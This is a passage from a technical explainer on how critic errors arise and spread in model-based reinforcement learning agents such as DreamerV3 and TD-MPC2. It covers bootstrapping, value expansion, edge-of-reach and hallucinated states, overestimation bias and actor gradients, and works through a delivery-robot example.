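The choice of target matters in practice for two reasons. First, DreamerV3 also trains the critic on replayed sequences, which contain real costs. The critic therefore has some information that the model's cost predictor lacks, and targets that rely more on the critic spread that information further. Second, rollouts start from states encoded from real observations and can drift away from anything in the recordings. A target that bootstraps early uses the critic at a state that still resembles recorded ones, where many fresh rollouts have trained it. Neither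 effect protects against an error that the model makes everywhere, including in the first step.

### How slowly a shared error fades

Suppose for now that the world model is perfect, but the critic's prediction is 10 too low at every state. A one-step target adds one correct cost to the critic's prediction for the next state, discounted by 0.997, so the target is 9.97 too low. If the critic then matched its targets exactly, 99.7% of its error would remain after this round of training, which researchers call a *backup*.

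For the λ-return, the surviving share follows from the backward recursion. Let $f_k$ be the share that survives in the target of a state with k steps left in the rollout. Then

$$f_0 = 1, \qquad f_k = \gamma\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda f_{k-1}\right]$$

With γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, $f_{15}$ = 0.968. About 97% of the error remains after a backup, even though the target contains up to 15 correct costs, because those steps make up so little of the discounted total.

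| Target at γ = 0.997 | Share of a uniform error that survives one backup | Backups needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 99.7% | 231 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.95, 15 steps | 96.8% | 22 |
| 15 steps, no mixing (λ = 1) | 95.6% | 16 |

The λ-return removes the error about ten times as fast as the one-step target, even though the surviving shares look alike. This calculation somewhat overstates the λ-return's speed, because only the first state of a rollout has all 15 steps ahead of it. Averaged over all 15 trained positions, 98.1% of the error survives each backup, so halving it takes 37 backups. The number of training steps is much larger, because each step moves the critic only a small part of the way to its targets.

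An error confined to a single state $s_0$ disappears once the critic matches its target, because that target does not include the critic's prediction for $s_0$ unless the robot returns there within the rollout. Until then, the error can enter the targets of states that lead to $s_0$. Errors last when many connected states share them.

### Targets that move with the critic

Another difficulty with bootstrapping is that the target changes whenever the critic does. If the network represents two neighbouring positions on the plaza almost identically, an update that raises the prediction at one by 1 will raise the prediction at the other by nearly 1. When the target for the earlier position depends on the prediction for the later one, that target also rises by nearly 1, and the gap that the update was meant to close remains. A few rollouts with unusually high costs can push up the predictions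 for a whole region in this way, and the targets rise with them.

The usual remedy is to compute targets from an older copy of the critic. DreamerV2 refreshes this copy every 100 training steps. Between refreshes, updates to the critic do not affect its targets, so the critic has time to average out chance differences between rollouts.

DreamerV3 instead computes the targets from the current critic and uses the slow-moving copy in an additional loss term, which pulls the critic's predictions towards the copy's. After every training step, the copy's weights become 98% of their previous value plus 2% of the critic's current weights, so half of a lasting change in the critic's weights reaches the copy after about 34 steps. Hafner and colleagues add this term because the critic's targets depend on its own predictions. This damps sudden changes in the critic's predictions but still lets a correction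 at one state affect the targets for other states immediately.

Using a slowly updated copy of the critic to compute targets steadies training but does not make the targets correct. If the critic is 10 too low everywhere, the copy is too, and the error fades at least as slowly as in the calculation above. The copy also delays good updates as much as bad ones.

### Dreamer with and without a critic

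*Dream to Control*, the first Dreamer paper, tested whether a critic makes up for short rollouts. It compared three agents on simulated control tasks at a range of imagination horizons: Dreamer; a version without a value network, whose actor trained on the truncated sum of imagined rewards; and PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans its actions online. With the value network, Dreamer depended less on the horizon for its final performance and could solve tasks that require long foresight.

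The comparison between the two versions of Dreamer is more informative than the one with PlaNet, because Dreamer and PlaNet also differ in how they choose actions. Over 20 tasks, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after five million environment steps, against 332 for PlaNet. These results date from 2019, and Dreamer's actor was trained by a different method from DreamerV3's, but the weakness of truncated sums does not depend on that method.

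### Value expansion

Other researchers started with agents that learn from real experience and added a few imagined steps to the critic's targets. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018) named this method in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. To compute a target, they start from a recorded transition, use the model to simulate H further steps under the current actor, and then bootstrap.

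They also derived a bound on the squared error of such an estimate:

$$\text{MSE}(\hat V_H) \le c_1^2\,\epsilon^2 + (1 + c_2\,\epsilon)\,\gamma^{2H}\,\text{MSE}_{\text{imagined}}(\hat V)$$

Here ε bounds how far the imagined states can be from the true ones within H steps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how sharply rewards and values change between nearby states. The last factor is the critic's squared error at the imagined states where the rollouts end. With a perfect model, ε is 0 and the critic's squared error is multiplied by $\gamma^{2H}$. This leaves 82% of the error for γ = 0.99 and ten steps, and 91% for DreamerV3's γ and horizon.

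The bound depends on the critic's error at the imagined end states, but Feinberg and colleagues' baseline trains the critic only on recorded states, where it tends to be more accurate. They found that this mismatch can cancel the benefit of looking ahead even if the model is perfect. Their solution, the *TD-k trick*, also trains the critic on the imagined states along the way, using the remaining steps of the rollout to compute each state's target. Dreamer's λ-returns do much the same for every imagined state before the last.

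Feinberg and colleagues tested value expansion on the simulated locomotion tasks cheetah, swimmer and walker. It learned faster than the baseline, DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm without a world model, and faster than a method that mixes imagined transitions into the replay buffer. They used a horizon of ten steps for cheetah and swimmer, but the same kind of model was too inaccurate for walker, so they used three steps there and gained less.

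A further experiment used the simulator itself in place of the learned model of the cheetah, which removed all model error. With the TD-k trick, longer rollouts kept improving learning, but each additional step helped less. Without the trick, performance got worse once rollouts exceeded a certain length. Since the model was perfect, the harm must have come from the critic's predictions at states on which it had not trained.

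*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduces STEVE, a method that chooses the horizon automatically so that it doesn't have to be tuned for each task. STEVE trains several copies of the dynamics model, the reward predictor and the critic. For each rollout length, it computes a target with every combination of copies. It then averages over the lengths, weighting each in inverse proportion to the variance of its targets, so lengths at which the copies agree count for more.

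Suppose the one-, two- and three-step targets in the worked rollout average 5.5, 4.24 and 4.807 over the copies, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 2. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.5, and the combined target is 4.68. At another state, the agent might put most of the weight on a different length, whereas with λ = 0.95 the weights are the same at every state.

Buckman and colleagues illustrated the difference on a small task in which the critic only had to estimate the value of a fixed policy. With a perfect model, both fixed-length expansion and STEVE needed a fifth as many samples as one-step learning. With a noisy model, fixed-length expansion diverged (its errors grew instead of shrinking), while STEVE reached the right answer with half as many samples as one-step learning. STEVE also did well on larger tasks, and on the hardest ones, including a simulated humanoid, it was the only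 method compared that learned much within five million frames.

STEVE's weights measure disagreement among the models, not error. Buckman and colleagues report finding no reliable way to estimate the bias of the targets, so they left it out of the weights. If none of the models has trained on enough cyclists, all of them predict a low risk of collision on the plaza. The variance is then small, so STEVE gives the wrong target a large weight.

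### Longer rollouts in a perfect model

These experiments suggest that better world models would allow longer rollouts and better critics, but later work casts doubt on how large the gain would be. In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) noted that value expansion performed worse than simpler methods that use imagined data with one-step targets, and that researchers generally blamed accumulating model errors. Palenicek and colleagues tested this explanation by using the true simulator as the model.

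In the extended study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) trained agents on five continuous control tasks, with nine training runs per setting. The basic agent is SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from recorded transitions. They added 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 model steps to the critic's targets, using either the simulator or a learned model. For comparison, they extended the targets with recorded steps instead of imagined ones, using Retrace, which reduces the influence of recorded actions that the current actor would be less likely to choose.

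No variant improved beyond five steps. With the perfect model, final performance was at most about 20% higher than plain SAC's. The learned model gave no considerable gain. Retrace did about as well without any model and ran up to 15 times as fast at a length of five steps. On four simplified Atari games with DQN, which has a value network but no separate actor, adding up to ten steps did not help even with the perfect model.

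Palenicek and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the targets at 25 points during training. At each point, they took 10,000 recorded state-action pairs, generated 100 targets per pair for every horizon and compared them with the results of 300-step rollouts in the simulator. Targets from longer rollouts reproduced the spread of the true outcomes better. But the average target was nearly the same at all horizons, so SAC's critic already had little average error for longer rollouts to correct. Averaging over the recorded states could, however, hide errors in opposite directions at individual states.

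The variance of the targets, on the other hand, grew by orders of magnitude with the horizon, but two further experiments suggest that this does not explain the missing gains. In one, they replaced SAC with DDPG, whose actor always takes the same action in the same state. Since the simulator is also deterministic, longer rollouts added no variance, yet the gains flattened out in the same way. In the other, they averaged 30 rollouts for each critic target, again without a noticeable effect. Changing the discount factor made no difference either, though they tried this on only one task, balancing a pendulum. The study did not establish why the gains flattened out.

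Palenicek and colleagues also tried using the extra steps to train the actor instead of the critic, by following the effect of each action through the model. Long rollouts then badly hurt training. On one task, the training signal became unstable from three steps on in the perfect simulator, but only from 20 steps on in the learned model. A more accurate model does not help if the training signal computed through it is unstable. DreamerV3 avoids this problem because its actor learns without tracing the effects of actions through the model.

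These results apply only partly to Dreamer. SAC learns from real transitions and rewards even with zero model steps, so the model only refines targets already grounded in experience. Dreamer's actor trains entirely on imagined states, and even its one-step imagined targets use a predicted cost. If its model is wrong about the plaza, shortening the rollout does not give the actor real data to learn from. Palenicek and colleagues leave out methods that treat imagined transitions as additional training data, because a perfect model clearly helps there. Their study is good evidence that extending a rollout beyond a few steps adds little to an already accurate critic, but it does not show that Dreamer would gain little from a better world model.

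Choosing the rollout length is still a problem. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*, describe value expansion as highly sensitive to this choice and propose removing the learned critic. Their method, which borrows from optimal control theory, runs the model forward for K steps, then works backwards through the rollout to calculate how a small change in each state would affect the costs that follow. The actor trains on these sensitivities. In their experiments on control tasks such as a pendulum, a swimmer and a hopping robot, the method outperformed a value-expansion version of DDPG and coped better with unfamiliar starting states.

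Without a critic there is no fit error, but the problem of truncating the sum of rewards comes back. The backward calculation starts from a terminal reward if the designers have supplied one, and otherwise from zero. If it starts from zero, nothing after step K affects the actor. The method also assumes that the reward function is known and, in its main form, that the environment is deterministic. It suits a pendulum better than a delivery robot, whose largest penalties may come from a cyclist who appears once in fifty crossings, well after the rollout has ended.

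## Where systematic critic error comes from

Some of a critic's errors are random, varying from state to state and shrinking as the critic trains on more rollouts. Others are systematic, with causes that more training doesn't remove. For instance, a prediction may enter the critic's targets without any target ever correcting it. Systematic errors have several sources, which differ in the part of the total error they add to and in whether they make the critic too optimistic.

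### States that appear only at the end of a rollout

The critic's predicted cost for the last state of an imagined rollout is used in the targets for earlier states, but the last state gets no target. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier, because the critic then trains on it there. Suppose, however, that every recording of the delivery robot stays at least 15 steps from the harbour gate. A 15-step rollout can then reach the gate only in its last step, whatever the actor does, so the critic never trains on the gate.

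In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call such states *edge-of-reach*. Rollouts from the available start states can reach them in the final step, but no policy can reach them sooner. When the model's transitions are random, almost every state has some chance of appearing sooner, so the definition also includes states for which that chance is tiny.

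With DreamerV3's settings, if the critic's prediction at the gate is 100 too low, the target for the state just before it is 99.7 too low. The target for the first state of the rollout is 47 too low, because the prediction at the gate has a weight of γ¹⁵ × λ¹⁴ in that target. The critic learns these targets, and other rollouts that end in the affected states carry the error further from the gate. All of this is fit error. No rollout goes beyond the gate, even though the model may predict well what happens there.

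The critic's untrained predictions can be too high or too low. The actor favours states with a low predicted cost, so it steers towards gates where the critic underestimates the cost and away from those where it overestimates it. The errors that continue to affect the actor are therefore mostly optimistic.

Sims and colleagues found the problem while studying offline agents, which learn from fixed recordings. These agents train a dynamics model on the recordings, use it to generate rollouts of one to five steps from recorded states, and train SAC, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, on those rollouts. Without further precautions, the agents fail. Researchers had blamed errors in the dynamics model, so they added a penalty wherever the model seemed uncertain.

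To test whether model error is the whole problem, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else the same. The simulator has no model uncertainty, so all these methods' penalties drop to zero and the methods become identical. The table shows average scores over six training runs for MOBILE, the best of the earlier methods, on three simulated walking robots. A score of 100 is about what an expert policy achieves. The recordings came from a half-trained agent ("medium"), from that agent's training history ("mixed"), or from half-trained and expert agents together ("medium-expert").

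| Robot | Medium: learned model → true dynamics | Mixed: learned model → true dynamics | Medium-expert: learned model → true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. It barely changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" without model error applies to most of these tasks but not all.

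The size of the critic's predictions is also evidence that the error doesn't come from the model. On one Walker2d dataset, an agent that used a learned model and no penalty ended up with predicted values above 10¹⁰. Values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true ones.

Sims and colleagues tested the cause directly in a small task in which a point moves across a plane. The model was correct, but rollouts stopped after 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 training epochs. The actor then began to aim at places where the critic had never trained, and after about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states. By the end it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. The agent learned the task when the team inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach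 states only, which changed the values of 0.4% of the states sampled during training.

The agents in the experiments used a critic that rates actions as well as states. DreamerV3 differs from those agents in ways that probably help. Its rollouts are longer, and it keeps collecting experience, so a robot drawn to the harbour gate will record the real gate, and later rollouts can start there. Dreamer 4 gets no new recordings, so a state at the edge of what its rollouts reach stays at the edge.

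Sims and colleagues also tried their remedy, a more pessimistic critic, on an offline version of DreamerV2 with a five-step horizon, and its scores rose. They rose further when the agent kept the penalty for model uncertainty, which suggests that model errors mattered there too.

### Impossible states with arbitrary values

Edge-of-reach states can be ordinary, but a world model can also generate impossible states, such as one in which the robot is halfway inside a wall. The real robot can never reach such a state, so real experience can't correct the critic's prediction for it.

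*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) proposed that these *hallucinated states* are a major reason agents with imperfect models fail. When the critic updates a real state's value by bootstrapping from a hallucinated state, it copies an arbitrary value to the real state, and the policy then acts on that value.

Jafferjee and colleagues illustrated this with Borderworld, a grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre and an unreachable border. A neural network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one cell to the left will probably predict the same move even when it would put the agent inside the border. The researchers built this mistake into an otherwise perfect model and initialised the agent's values optimistically, so the border cells had high values from the start.

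The agents all used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state and has no separate actor. They followed Sutton's Dyna design and learned from both real and simulated steps, but they used the model in different ways:

- *Forward, one-step*: the model predicts what follows a state, and each state on the simulated path learns from the next one.
- *Forward, multi-step*: the model predicts a longer path, and only the real state at its beginning learns from the value at its end.
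- *Backward, one-step*: the model predicts which state could have come before, and that state learns from the one after it.
- *Backward, multi-step*: the model predicts a longer path backwards from a real state, and the simulated states learn from the value of that real state.

Both forward variants update the values of real states towards those of simulated states. The backward one-step variant can do the same if its path enters the border and comes out again. All three soon stopped collecting reward, while Q-learning without a model kept improving. After 100,000 steps, cells near the border had high learned values even though the only reward was at the centre. The backward multi-step variant, which bootstraps only from real states, learned faster than Q-learning, as did a backward one-step version limited to a single simulated step.

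In the error decomposition, a hallucinated state begins as a dynamics error, and the critic's arbitrary value for it adds a fit error. Dreamer trains its critic on imagined states, which reduces the fit error, but this can be slow. In Borderworld, the forward one-step variant also trained on the border cells, and their values fell over time, but they still misled the agent after 100,000 steps. Even a perfect fit would leave the dynamics error. If the model predicts that the robot can drive through a wall and continue on the other side, the critic will correctly learn that this route is short in the model.

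The experimenters made the hallucinated values in Borderworld optimistic, but such values don't have to be. For a more natural test, Jafferjee and colleagues used three standard tasks (balancing a pole, avoiding puddles and catching falling objects), with randomly initialised values and a model learned from experience. The same three variants did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks. On the pole task, the two variants that bootstrap only from real states found the best policy after about 5,000 real steps, and Q-learning had not matched it after 20,000.

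Results in an extended version of the paper are less uniform. With a model pretrained on 100,000 recorded transitions, every variant except the forward multi-step one beat Q-learning on the pole task. The backward version with a single simulated step never bootstraps from a hallucinated state, but it did worse than Q-learning on the puddle task, probably because it spreads information about the goal too slowly. The variants therefore differ in more than their exposure to hallucinated values, so the benchmark results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than those from Borderworld.

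Fresh experience can correct such mistakes in the model, as it does in DreamerV3. In the extended experiments, updating the model every 32 steps helped some variants, but the three that learn from simulated states still generally did worse than the backward multi-step variant. Fresh experience also corrects only optimistic errors. If the model wrongly predicts a pit in a safe street, the agent avoids the street and never collects the data that would correct the prediction.

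Gu and colleagues expect the opposite for optimistic errors. They describe a loop in which the actor drifts towards unrealistic regions, where the model is less accurate, and this inaccuracy biases the critic further. They give the loop as background and don't test it. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the agent tries its new behaviour in the real environment soon enough, which an offline agent never does.

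### Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates

A critic can become too optimistic even when its errors are random and centred on zero, if its training target uses the highest of several estimates.

Suppose the robot is approaching a junction with four streets, and the remaining cost is 40 whichever it takes. The critic's prediction for each street is independently 6 too high or 6 too low, with equal probability. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best available action, so the target for the state before the junction uses the lowest of the four predictions. That is 34 unless all four are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 16. On average the lowest prediction is 34.75, or 5.25 below the true cost, even though each prediction is correct on average.

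The bias grows with the number of actions. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) analysed the case of *n* equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The average bias, before discounting, is then

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For errors of up to 6, the bias is 3.6 with four streets and 5.4 with twenty. The bias can also accumulate, because the target for each state includes the next state's bias and adds its own. In the extreme case where every step has equally good alternatives and fresh errors, a bias of 5.25 per step could build up to about 1,745 at γ = 0.997.

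This is an optimistic fit error, and it can occur without a world model. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found it in DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), who introduced the algorithm TD3, showed the same error in actor-critic methods whose critics also rate individual actions. The targets in these methods use the action that the actor would choose instead of an explicit minimum. But training has pushed the actor towards the action with the lowest predicted cost, so the effect is similar.

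Dreamer's critic has less of this bias because it evaluates the current actor and doesn't compare actions. If the actor takes each of the four streets in a quarter of the rollouts, the errors average out and the average target is 40, which is correct.

Some bias remains, because the actor trains on the critic's predictions and learns to choose the street with the lowest predicted cost. But the rollouts then follow that street, and the imagined costs there pull the prediction back up towards 40. Q-learning, by contrast, can keep using a low prediction for an action it never takes.

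### When a planner collects the data

TD-MPC2 plans at every decision, and its actor suggests actions to the planner. The planner chooses what the robot does, and the agent trains on recordings of those actions. The critic therefore learns the value of the actor's behaviour from data the planner collected.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that this mismatch can lead to very large overestimates. They ran the actor without the planner for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted rewards it earned, and compared this average with the critic's prediction. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

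| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate of the actor's value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the critic predicted more than 20 times the reward the actor earned. In high-dimensional tasks like this one, the error did not shrink towards zero during training.

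The critic's target combines a recorded step with an estimate of how well the actor would do from the next state. The actor may choose an action there that the planner would reject. If the critic overestimates that action's value, the actor learns to prefer it, but the planner keeps choosing something else. The overvalued action never appears in the recordings, so nothing corrects its value.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six states, two of them endpoints, in which the critic overestimates the worse endpoint. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better endpoint, which has a reward of 10, so it never visits the worse one, and the error goes uncorrected. Starting on the right, the same error leads the planner to the worse endpoint. An agent that simply followed the critic would have gone to the overestimated endpoint immediately and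 corrected its value.

More exploration does not necessarily solve the problem. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the performance gap between the planner and the actor, and the bound grows with the critic's earlier errors. They also show that a larger performance gap requires a larger difference in behaviour, so the recordings contain fewer of the actor's preferred actions. They describe the bound as quite loose, so it shows only that the gap can grow during training.

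The measurements compare the critic with real returns, so they combine all the errors except specification error. A modified version of TD-MPC2 that keeps the actor close to the planner's recorded actions had much smaller overestimates on all four tasks, which is the evidence that the mismatch causes most of the overestimate. The modification also more than doubled the average final score across the humanoid tasks, so the bias had harmed behaviour as well as predictions.

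DreamerV3 avoids this mismatch because its actor chooses the actions both in the real environment and in imagination. Dreamer 4 trains on recordings of human players, but the actor's imagined actions determine the critic's targets. If the actor takes an action that no player took, the critic still receives a target for it, but that target depends on the world model predicting the result of an action outside its training data. The risk therefore moves from fit error to dynamics error.

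### Models trained to predict value

The world models discussed so far learn to predict observations, or codes that represent them. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves. This saves it from modelling details that don't affect the outcome, such as the colour of a passing car.

The idea behind such models is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Two models are value-equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they produce the same one-step targets for the critic, even if they differ in every other respect.

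Suppose the plaza is clear 90% of the time and blocked the other 10%. The robot's remaining cost is 20 when the plaza is clear and 70 when it is blocked, so the average is 25. For the current actor, a model that always predicts a single "half-busy" plaza with a remaining cost of 25 gives the critic the same target as a model that predicts both situations correctly.

The difference appears when the actor changes. If it learns to take a detour whenever the plaza is blocked, the cost of that case drops from 70 to 30 and the true average drops to 21. The simplified model has no blocked plaza, so the actor can't practise the detour there and the model can't show this improvement. If the actor instead learns to drive faster, the cost might drop to 15 when the plaza is clear and rise to 200 when it is blocked, for an average of 33.5. With its half-busy plaza, the simplified model may well predict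 a low cost for fast driving. A prediction of 20 would be too low by 13.5, which is an optimistic error.

Errors in the learned dynamics can make the critic's values too high or too low. They also appear just when the agent needs the model to compare its current behaviour with something new. *What model does MuZero learn?* found that MuZero's model generalised poorly to unseen policies, which limited how much planning could improve the current policy.

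*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why accuracy on one set of policies gives so little protection. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Value equivalence is a local property that holds for chosen policies, whereas a model is safe in this sense only if it preserves the ranking across all the policies the agent might consider. (The paper makes a similar point about the simulation lemma, which bounds the size of the error but does not guarantee the ranking.)

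The loss function can introduce another error. A common way to train such a model is to let it predict a next state, look up the critic's value there, and penalise the squared difference from a target based on what really happened. If the model draws its next state at random, the expected loss is

$$\big(\text{mean prediction} - \text{mean target}\big)^2 + \text{variance of predictions} + \text{variance of targets}$$

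The middle term penalises the model for predicting more than one outcome. In the plaza example, the targets have a variance of 225. A model with the correct probabilities for the clear and blocked plaza has predictions with the same variance, so its expected loss is 450. A model that always predicts a half-busy plaza has the same mean but no variance, so its expected loss is only 225, even though it is less realistic.

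The loss can also distort the critic if it trains the critic's weights. Suppose the model keeps its two correct outcomes. The loss is then lowest when the critic assigns 25 to both, which removes the variance of the predictions. The average is still correct, but the value is 5 too high for the clear plaza and 45 too low for the blocked one. Voelcker and colleagues (2025) showed that losses of this kind, including MuZero's, are miscalibrated as researchers normally use them, so minimising them does not always lead to the correct model and values.

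DreamerV3 trains its world model on observations, rewards and episode endings, so its critic's errors do not shape the model in this way. TD-MPC2 is in between, because the loss that trains its model to predict the codes of later observations also trains it on rewards and values.

### Rare costs

An agent's predictions can miss a rare but severe cost because it is missing from the data. Suppose crossing the plaza costs a robot 30, and 1 crossing in 100 ends in a collision that costs another 1,000. The true expected cost is 40. Taking the road costs 35, so the robot should avoid the plaza.

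The world model has to learn the collision risk from recordings. If it trains on 100 recorded crossings and reproduces the frequency it finds there, there are three possibilities:

| Collisions in 100 recorded crossings | Probability | Predicted cost of the plaza | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 30 | plaza |
| One | 37% | 40 | road |
| Two or more | 26% | 50 or more | road |

Averaged over all possible sets of recordings, the predicted cost is 40, which is correct. But whenever the robot chooses the plaza, the prediction is 10 too low. The estimate becomes biased once the robot acts on it, because high estimates keep it away from the plaza and low ones don't. (This is a small instance of what decision theorists call the optimiser's curse.)

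The missing collision is a dynamics error. A robot that keeps learning will eventually correct it, but only after a collision, and it has a 37% chance of completing another hundred crossings without one. Recordings of careful drivers make the problem worse, because they contain fewer collisions than the robot's own driving would cause.

Even if the recordings contain collisions at the right rate, the cost predictor can underestimate the average cost. Neural networks have trouble with numbers of very different sizes, so designers often compress large values with a logarithm before training. Suppose a network can't predict which crossings will end in a collision and learns the average of log(1 + cost), where the extra cost is 0 in 99 crossings and 1,000 in one. That average is 0.069, which converts back to a predicted cost of 0.07 per crossing, when the true average is 10. This cost-prediction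 error is always optimistic for rare, high costs. DreamerV3 avoids it with the two-hot method described earlier, which averages the values of the bins on their original scale.

Even when the model and the cost predictor are right, few imagined rollouts contain the collision, so the critic's prediction drifts down towards 30 between collisions and jumps up after one. These errors average out over many training steps, so they aren't a systematic bias. But most of the time, the actor trains on a critic that is slightly too optimistic.

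### Wrongly predicted endings

Even a small error in the continuation flag compounds if it recurs at every step, because the flag multiplies all later penalties. If the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and its episode never ends, the total discounted penalty at γ = 0.997 is 333. If the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of an ending at every step, the flag is 0.99 and each step multiplies the future by 0.997 × 0.99 = 0.987. The total then falls to 77, less than a quarter of the correct value.

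The way designers record data can teach the model to predict false endings. A simulator often stops an episode after a fixed time, although the task would continue. If designers record this cutoff as a real ending, the model will learn that episodes sometimes end for no visible reason.

If a model wrongly predicts that an episode will end, the state looks better than it is when the future holds costs, and worse when it holds rewards. When the future holds rewards, the dangerous mistake is to miss a real ending, which makes the state look too good. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every step of progress and has a 1% chance per step of a crash that ends the episode. Ignoring any penalty for the crash itself, its expected total reward is about 77 with a discount factor of 0.997. A model that never predicts the crash gives 333.

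A false ending can also hide an untrained prediction. In Sims and colleagues' analysis, a next state needs a trained value only if the episode continues there, because the target doesn't use that value when the episode ends. If the model wrongly ends the delivery at the harbour gate, a remaining cost of zero replaces the critic's arbitrary value for the gate in the target. Zero is still optimistic if the robot has a long way to go.

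Rare penalties and episode endings often occur together, because designers tend to end an episode after a crash. Suppose the robot would incur another 300 in penalties after the plaza. A collision adds 1,000 but avoids the 300 by ending the episode. Ignoring discounting, the correct expected total is 30 + 1% × 1,000 + 99% × 300 = 337. A model that misses the collision predicts 330, so the error is 7 instead of the 10 it would be if the episode continued after a collision.

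If the designers had set the cost of a collision at only 200, the correct total would be 329. A model without collisions would be slightly too pessimistic, because a crash would add less to the total than finishing the delivery. Correcting the model would teach the robot that collisions lower its total cost, and only changing the cost formula would fix that.

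## How critic error enters the actor's update

In DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, the critic's errors change the agent's behaviour only through the actor's training. Each training step computes a *gradient*, the direction of change in the actor's weights θ that would raise the actor's loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Some large critic errors leave the gradient's direction unchanged and some tiny ones reverse it, depending partly on how the agent computes the gradient.

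### The score-function route

Suppose the actor chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and q(s,a) is the average λ-return that follows. The predicted cost from s is the sum of π(a|s) q(s,a) over all actions. A change in the weights shifts these probabilities, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,q(s,a) = \sum_a q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(a|s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

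The last step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. Statisticians call ∇log π the *score*, which gives this route its name. The agent can estimate the average by sampling an action, computing the λ-return and multiplying it by the score. This doesn't require knowing how the world model turned the action into a return. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

DreamerV3 applies it at each step of an imagined rollout. In terms of cost, the actor loss that Hafner and colleagues use is

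$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \left(\frac{G^\lambda_t - \hat V(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big]\right)$$

The difference $G^\lambda_t - \hat V(s_t)$ is the *advantage*. When it is negative, the action led to a smaller total penalty than the critic had predicted, and training makes that action more likely. The last term rewards random choices, which keeps the actor exploring. S is a scaling factor.

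The critic appears twice in the advantage. Its predictions for later states are part of the λ-return, and its prediction for the current state is the *baseline* subtracted from that return. Errors in these two places have very different effects.

### Errors that cancel

The baseline depends on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat V(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\big] = \hat V(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a|s) = \hat V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

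because the probabilities always add up to 1. This holds for any number in place of $\hat V(s)$, so a baseline that is wrong by 3 or by 3,000 leaves the average gradient unchanged.

Now let e(s,a) be the average error that the critic's later predictions add to the λ-return after action a. It adds $\sum_a e(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(a|s)$ to the gradient. If the error is the same for every action, it factors out of the sum and vanishes like the baseline. If it varies, something remains. Suppose the actor assigns each action an adjustable number $z_a$ and converts these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The error then changes the gradient with respect to $z_a$ by

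$$\pi(a|s)\,\big(e(s,a) - \bar e(s)\big)$$

where $\bar e(s)$ is the error averaged over the actor's choices. This is zero for every action only if all the actions that the actor might take have the same error.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose action A, with a true remaining cost of 10, or action B, with a cost of 12. The actor currently picks each half the time. The table shows what happens when the critic adds various errors to the two λ-returns. The last column gives the gradient with respect to $z_A$, which for two equally likely actions is a quarter of the difference between their predicted costs (A minus B). A negative number means training makes A more likely.

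| Error in the λ-return | Predicted cost of A | Predicted cost of B | Average absolute error | Gradient for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 on both | 7 | 9 | 3 | −0.5 |
| −3 on A only | 7 | 12 | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| −3 on B only | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| +3 on A only | 13 | 12 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

An error of −3 on both actions changes nothing, but the same error on B alone lowers B's estimated value to 9 and reverses the preference, even though the average error across the two actions is half as large. A pessimistic error on A distorts a single update as much as an equally large optimistic error on B. Over many updates, optimistic errors tend to do more harm because the actor shifts toward actions the critic overvalues.

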